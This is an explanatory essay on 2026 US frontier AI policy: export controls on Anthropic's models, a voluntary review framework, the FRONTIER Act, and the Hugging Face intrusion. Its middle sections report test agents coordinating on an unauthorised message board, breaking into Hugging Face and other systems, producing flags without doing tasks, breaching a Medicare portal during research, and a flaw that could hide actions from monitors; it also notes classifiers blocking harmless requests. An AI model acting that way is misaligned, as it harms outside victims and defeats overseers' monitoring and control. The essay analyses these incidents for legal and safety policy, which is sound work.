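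The government hasn't published its own evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards it had before and after the episode and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But outsiders can't tell whether the gap justified the suspension without seeing the evaluation.

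Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) to close the gap. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not the executive order. He sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a rule, as Lawfare explains. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said this letter needed no review by other departments.

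It is doubtful whether the law covers access to a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, including Russia and China, while his letter covered nearly all foreigners.

The word "export" also poses a problem. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release". Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters, design or code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

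Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. Access to a model could therefore leak the technology itself. But the export rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it, so the mere possibility of extraction doesn't seem to be enough. The government has a better case for foreign employees who work directly with the parameters, because they have the technology itself.

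A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on similar grounds. A week later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on conditions much like those of a licence. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these two models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to DW.

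### A voluntary scheme or a licence?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The centre, a liberal think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the scheme as a partnership with industry. Section 3(c) of the order also rules out reading it as authorising a mandatory licence or preclearance.

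Events since June give the centre's claim some support. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. Given Kessler's remark about tools, it is hard to see such requests as ordinary.

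Still, OpenAI agreed to a request, and it isn't clear that launching without approval would have broken any law. Anthropic did need a licence, but it was an export licence, and the requirement applied to one company for 18 days. Neither company refused a review and released its model anyway. A developer that did so would test how voluntary the framework is, and to prevail, the government might have to defend its reading of "export" in court.

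The scheme also gives companies less certainty than a licence would about what they are allowed to do. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, but three days after release it lost the right to serve foreign customers.

| | Statutory licence, as usually designed | Framework of August 2026 | Export-control letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
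| Who is subject to it | Every developer above the threshold | Companies that agree to take part | Anthropic |
| Criteria | In published law or regulations | Classified threshold and unpublished terms | None in the letter |
| Time limit | Fixed deadline for a decision | Up to 30 days of access, with no decision due | Until BIS revised or withdrew it |
| Reasons | Written reasons for a refusal | No known duty to give reasons | No specific reasons |
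| Challenge | Appeal to a tribunal or court | No enforceable rights under the order | Licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit |

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of the information missing from the table's last column. Their letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), contained twelve questions. The members wanted to know what evidence Commerce had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, who could restore access, and on what criteria and timetable. Under a well-drafted statute, a developer would know most of the answers before it started training a model.

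Anthropic also asked for a "statutory process", and it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complains in TechCentral.ie that a voluntary framework for closed models concentrates the uncertainty on a handful of companies. But Kessler told the House committee that more regulation didn't mean more national security.

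A statutory licence has drawbacks too. Developers would know from a published threshold exactly what score to stay under, and a fixed deadline may expire while testers are still trying to understand an unfamiliar ability. An ordinary licensing procedure also could not match the speed of the June letter, which took a model off the market within hours. The Center for American Progress would keep a power to act quickly but make it temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The government could then act as fast as Lutnick did without leaving the criteria and duration to him.

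### Licences for users

Restricting access to a model in effect licenses its users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of organisations, and again with Mythos 5.

During the suspension, the government took over part of the decision about who could use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June, Lutnick exempted the organisations named in an annex to his second letter from the model's licence requirement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees. The government therefore vetted employers rather than individuals. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for these "trusted partners", but he didn't publish criteria that another hospital or security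 firm could try to meet.

The August framework hasn't settled who qualifies for early access, including whether foreign governments could. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but published criteria would make it easier to detect.

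OpenAI also sets different limits for ordinary and trusted users. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access, with less restrictive safeguards, through its Daybreak programme.

Anthropic says that when ordinary users send requests to Fable 5, its classifiers block plainly dangerous ones, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. This margin is larger than that of any earlier Anthropic model, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8.

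Defenders without special access find their legitimate work blocked. Security researchers objected to an earlier export control for a similar reason. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", meaning software that evades security measures to extract data or run outside commands. The members were mainly concerned about the surveillance trade. But when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, researchers objected that they might need licences to share an exploit with a foreign colleague or report a flaw to a foreign software maker. In 2017, the members added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

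The 2026 letter had no such exemptions when Lutnick sent it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked him to lift the restrictions, the Miami Herald reports. The Wassenaar definition was at least meant to cover only tools made for intrusion, whereas a frontier model also writes accounting software and patches the flaws it finds. Screening individual requests produces errors, but it comes closer to separating attack from defence than a rule about the whole model can.

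R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The suspension suggests they can also work on hosted models, since Anthropic cut off every user by midnight. The objection is much stronger for models that people can download.

### Open-weight models and time to patch

In July, AISI estimated that two open-weight models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI turned away could wait for a comparable open-weight model.

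The framework does nothing about this, because open models are exempt and Chinese developers have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that administration officials told companies in August they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

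Until the government extends review to open models, an American developer can avoid it by publishing a model's parameters. But smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Supporters of restricted access can reply that even a few months' head start is useful, because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable one. The executive order provides for a clearinghouse, run with industry, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The ten thousand serious vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview suggest that defenders have many flaws to repair.

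The argument depends on how quickly people install the patches. A large software company may do so in days, but a rural hospital or a small water utility may take far longer, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. The lead is also valuable only while defenders can use the model. If open-weight developers keep to their own schedule, a full 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of four to seven months, and private defenders don't yet have the model during the review. The June suspension was worse in this respect, because even the Glasswing partners had no access to Mythos 5 for the first two weeks.

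### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Accord shifts attention from the finished model to the developer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each is also to announce by then a process for controls that stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways.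 Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

These controls could apply while a model is still in testing or internal use, before the June order's review would normally begin. But the published milestones include no limits on using AI to build its successors and no qualifications for the auditor, whom the company hires.

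None of this is legally binding, though the White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, including by companies that didn't sign. That might matter if someone harmed by a model sued its developer for negligence. But the Accord gives the government no way to make a signatory hire an auditor by the end of December. The Associated Press reported that by early November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

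## The Hugging Face intrusion: attacks by models still under test

By the time the six companies signed the White House Accord, several developers had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The best-documented case was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The intrusion

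OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a large set of capture-the-flag tasks. As is usual in such tests, they ran without many of the safeguards in the company's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had set up without permission. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research,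 which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions, according to the blogger Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
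| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent has attacked it |
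| 19 July | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own network prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI therefore discovered its role nine days after the break-in started and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

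Most of these dates depend on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and didn't investigate the earlier warnings or the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they noted.

### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the published description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they got each flag.

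Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions online, but agrees that many agents kept going because of their beliefs about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so agents that already had their flags gained nothing by continuing.

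In transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and unethical, which contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Most joined anyway because they expected it to help the others, though some refused. During the main phase of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part.

Seven hundred agents is a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. If the agents had stayed isolated, most of them would probably never have found a way into Hugging Face, but the board let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others. A regulator would miss this spread if it judged a model by how often single agents misbehave in separate runs, as AISI did when it tested Astra.

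### Other incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, other developers checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, starting in April, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. Meta disclosed that one of its models had got online during a cyber test and hacked another company. Google also disclosed a test incident. AISI ran 122 tests with live internet access and counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them.

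An incident in Australia began with a research task, not a hacking test. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that in June, OpenAI asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It ran commands there, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

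OpenAI also reviewed what its agents had done on US federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

### Why a release rule would have missed these cases

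The June executive order wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

The order's approach wouldn't have worked for GPT-5.6 either. The model went on general sale on 9 July, and within days agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were taking part in the intrusion without the safeguards in the product sold to customers. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A release review might therefore correctly find the product safe without making the test any safer.

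More testing before release would increase this particular danger, because the conditions that make a cyber test more informative also make an escape more likely. A licensing authority would want many runs, large budgets and no refusals. The agents that drove the Hugging Face attack were the ones that did an extremely large amount of reasoning.

A capability threshold doesn't solve the problem if the developer has to run the test to learn whether the model has crossed it. The duty to contain a model has to start before the result is known. The law could apply that duty to an activity, such as running any model with tools and reduced safeguards, or it could require developers to assume that a new model is at least as capable as the last one.

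### Standards for containment

OpenAI's new internal rules give some idea of what a legal standard might contain. The company now monitors models' written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That scope would cover the Medicare case, which a rule limited to cyber tests would miss.

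Testers can switch off a model's refusals and still monitor what it does. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since studied this incident and improved its monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour.

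On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but the run continued. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A legislature could make this default legally binding. An inspector could check the logs to see when the alert came and when the run stopped, which is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous.

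Defining adequate isolation would be harder. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before July, and the agents still got out through flaws nobody had known about. A statute that listed approved controls would soon be out of date. The law could instead require developers to have skilled outsiders attack the test environment, and to repeat the tests whenever a more capable model arrives.

Complete isolation also makes some tests less realistic and others impossible. Models can't research public spending without some web access, and AISI accepted less realism when it kept its Zero Energy tests offline. Where a test needs the internet, the standard would have to rely on limited permissions, monitoring and a quick way to stop the run. AISI's own 19 unsanctioned actions suggest that the standard should apply to government testers too.

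### Duties on outside testers

Meta blamed Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, for a configuration mistake that let the model reach the internet. A containment law that applied only to developers wouldn't directly cover such a firm, but applying it only to the firm would be unfair, since the developer knows far more about what the model has done in training and may decide how many safeguards to remove.

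The simplest solution is probably to give the developer and the testing firm each a duty over what they control. The developer would have to tell the testing firm about known dangerous behaviour, and the testing firm would have to secure the environment and keep logs. Both would need the power to stop a run. If the law made the testing firm pay for all the damage, small firms might stop doing this work, and regulators would have to rely more on the developers' own results.

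### Deadlines for reporting

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it made the connection, so a reporting deadline would have changed little there. A deadline might have mattered more in the Medicare case. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the model got in on 18 June and OpenAI learned of it in August, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

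OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, and had learned that it was better to inform them even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. A victim in that position can't investigate or change its passwords until the developer tells it about the breach.

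If the law had required OpenAI to report the intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have known by 3 September at the latest. But OpenAI was unaware of the problem for at least 44 of the 84 days between the intrusion and the email, and a deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten that part of the delay. It may even discourage companies from reviewing their logs, since they would have to report only what they find.

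OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would need to come with a duty to keep and search such records. Otherwise, the most careful companies would report the most incidents and appear to be the worst offenders.

Legislators must also decide what counts as an incident. A definition limited to harm outside the company would exclude the June alert, which concerned only OpenAI's own systems but was the best chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Limiting the definition to break-ins would also leave out useful warnings. In October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The model hadn't compromised any system, but it had used one in a way nobody had authorised.

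That disclosure led to a new federal demand, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The White House's AI task force called notification and repair a national security obligation for all AI companies. Its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, so the company can evidently report hacks faster without a law.

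### Who committed the offence?

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prosecutors would have had a straightforward case against a person who had done the same things. But the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face, whose chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

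Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is slightly more flexible, because the offender needn't have a particular computer in mind. That would help prosecute someone who told an agent to break into anything it could find. But the offender must also know that the access is unauthorised, and OpenAI's staff didn't know about the access. Australia's government is considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke Australian law.

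The agents' written reasoning appears to contain the missing knowledge. One agent noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". A court can sometimes attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, but an AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person. If courts treated these records as a company's guilty knowledge, developers would have a reason to stop keeping records that are among the best tools for catching such attacks.

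Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compares an agent to a tool that does what somebody tells it to do, and has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cyber tests should be liable if the tests result in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He is right that blaming the agent does not help the victim. But OpenAI told its agents to exploit the software in the test, not to attack Hugging Face, so his comparison supports liability for carelessness better than it proves intent.

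A legislature could create an offence that doesn't depend on intent. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An offence of failing to contain a model could work the same way. The court would ask why OpenAI hadn't monitored the evaluations and why it let the June run continue. OpenAI's report provides much of the evidence.

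The FTC, meanwhile, is investigating under existing law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Indian Express reports in *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* that the agency took early steps in its investigation before OpenAI's July disclosure. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Unlike Wijk and colleagues, the FTC can compel answers.

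But its legal powers don't fit this incident well. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must generally show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. Hugging Face is a company rather than a consumer, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. The FTC may have a better case if a developer advertised more control over its models than it had.

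### The pauses

No authority ordered OpenAI to stop. The company disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main research model by 25 July. It then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Teams of agents then tried to escape from the research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

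These pauses did some of what a legal duty would aim to do. They covered training and internal use, where the executive order's review has no force, and OpenAI accepted significant costs and delays. The company could also act on technical details that a regulator would have needed time to understand. In June the government had pushed a released model off the market because of a gap in its safeguards, but in July the developer itself shut down a model that had broken into another company.

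The pauses came too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had briefly stopped its cyber tests in early July, after agents took over one of its internal systems, and restarted them on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. A law that required an approved explanation of the first failure before any restart might have prevented the attack. It would have had to require a real investigation, because OpenAI's security leaders hadn't understood the significance of the message board and could honestly have reported that they had fixed the known flaws.

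METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the cause, The Decoder reports. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Legally requiring developers to wait for the result would burden them much more than an 11-day pause, so a legislature would probably want to reserve the requirement for serious cases and let unrelated work continue.

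OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. In September, it said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. On 23 October, it announced that it had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

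A law could have required somebody to verify the repairs before training restarted. CAISI would struggle to do this on its small budget. The government would probably have to rely on outside reviewers such as METR and Redwood, and give them a right to the access that OpenAI now grants on its own terms.

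## The FRONTIER Act and the state laws: licensing auditors instead of models

METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's systems in 2026 because OpenAI allowed it. A bill before the US House of Representatives would give outside reviewers a legal right of access to the largest developers. The government would license the reviewers but would not require licences for the developers or their models.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two had released on 4 June, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

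### Who would be covered

Under the bill, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by training mostly after the initial run. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". Its other duties depend on what it and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous three years.

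| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report with each release; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Registration; published risk framework; annual audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

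A developer enters a higher tier of the FRONTIER Act only if it passes both a revenue test and a research spending test. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that tying the duties to research spending leaves smaller innovators free to build. But a company that raised $20 billion, spent it all on research and sold almost nothing would also stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor. If it never released a model, it wouldn't owe a transparency report either. A company that used its models only to build better ones might be in this position.

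Anthropic has drafted its own bill, based on a policy framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Replacing "both" with "either" in the FRONTIER Act would extend it to a company with a large research budget but no sales.

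### Frameworks, auditors and verifiers

A large developer would have to publish a risk framework and follow it. The framework would need to explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also need to cover how the company secures the model's parameters and responds to incidents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements.

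Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had kept to its framework. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the company could not make payment depend on the result. A company with a weak framework could still pass, because the auditor would check only compliance.

To fill that gap, a very large developer would have to hire an IVO to judge whether its framework and precautions were good enough, for internal use as well as release. The IVO could see unredacted records and question staff. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on that response. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to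 report again within seven days.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises this design because Congress wouldn't have to write detailed technical standards into a statute. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, adds that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. A fixed list of tests would have become outdated, given how quickly AISI's cyber tests became too easy.

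The bill is weaker on what happens when the IVO finds a problem. A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill does not plainly require it to make the fixes. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and much would depend on those rules. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

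The assessments would also start slowly. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, and the Under Secretary must then find a suitable applicant. Developers have up to a year after the first licence to hire an IVO, so they never have to hire one if no applicant qualifies. Even if the first licence is issued on the same day as the rules, these periods add up to about 18 months.

### Reporting incidents

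A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident but doesn't define it. The phrase seems to cover the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers against the limits of their task. California's SB 53, from which the bill takes much of its wording, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion caused neither. The federal version is better here, though a definition would keep the developer and the government from arguing in the first 72 hours about whether an incident counts.

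### What counts as catastrophic

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". The bill defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

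- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The cyberattack clause fits the capability that AISI measured in Mythos Preview and Astra. The definition covers the risk of damage, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for the damage to happen. The July intrusion caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but it could still be evidence that a more capable model might cause far more.

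The single-incident rule causes more trouble. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a thousand small clinics and water utilities, costing each one $2 million. The total is $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were a thousand separate incidents. The bill should make clear whether a campaign counts as one incident.

"Meaningful human oversight" is also vague. If a criminal directs the model closely, the attack falls outside the second clause, and prosecutors or regulators would have to rely on the first, which doesn't define "cyber weapon". It is unclear whether a person who starts an attack and approves each step without reading it provides meaningful oversight. In AISI's September test, Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission, which hardly seems like meaningful oversight.

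### Does the bill reach automated AI research?

No provision mentions it. The bill reaches automated AI research only through the general duties on internal use and through its emergency powers.

A large developer would have to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. An IVO could look at how the company used its models for research, and could recommend limits on that use if it thought the use made an escape more likely. But nobody would have to report the share of research done by AI, or how much AI was speeding the work up. The summary would not cover automated research if the developer's own assessment found no catastrophic risk in it.

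The definition of catastrophic risk makes such a finding less likely. Designing a successor isn't on its list of dangerous conduct. A model that escaped while doing research and then caused mass harm would qualify, but people could also lose control gradually, over several generations of models, with no single incident to point to.

The emergency powers would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, its internal use, or its use for a particular purpose. An order could therefore allow a model to be used for answering customers' questions but not for developing its successor. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to any later model trained substantially on the original's outputs, parameters or internal representations.

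That wording does not cover a likely form of self-improvement. If a model designs a better training method and writes the code for it, the successor needn't be trained on anything the first model produced. The Secretary could name the successor in an amended order, but only after learning that it exists.

All this depends on the Secretary finding an *imminent* catastrophic risk. The case for regulating RSI is mostly that it might become uncontrollable later, so the Secretary may be able to act only when it is too late to do much about it.

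### When benefits outweigh the risk

An IVO must judge whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

This looks like an expected-value test. If the benefits are worth *B*, and a catastrophe would cost *L* and has probability *p*, the model passes when *B* > *pL*. With benefits of $100 billion and a possible loss of $10 trillion, any probability below 1% is acceptable. If the next model is expected to bring twice the benefits, the limit rises to 2%. The test could therefore allow a more capable model to carry more risk, even though the people who bear that risk may not be the ones who benefit.

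The test also doesn't clearly require developers to make cheap safety improvements. In the same example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, so the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. If $1 billion of extra monitoring would cut the chance to 0.1%, it would reduce the expected loss by $40 billion, to $10 billion. But the developer has already met the standard without it.

Negligence law has a better test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under that test, the developer should buy the monitoring. The bill could keep its comparison of total benefits and risks and add a duty to take any further precaution that is worth its cost.

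Defenders of the definition can rightly reply that every workable standard tolerates some risk, and that requiring zero risk would ban frontier models altogether. But the bill also doesn't specify who estimates the benefits or which ones count. Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of software flaws would presumably count in its favour. A developer might also credit a research model with every medicine its successors could discover. Nobody can estimate the probability of losing control of those successors with much confidence either, so two careful IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

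### Thresholds that can only rise

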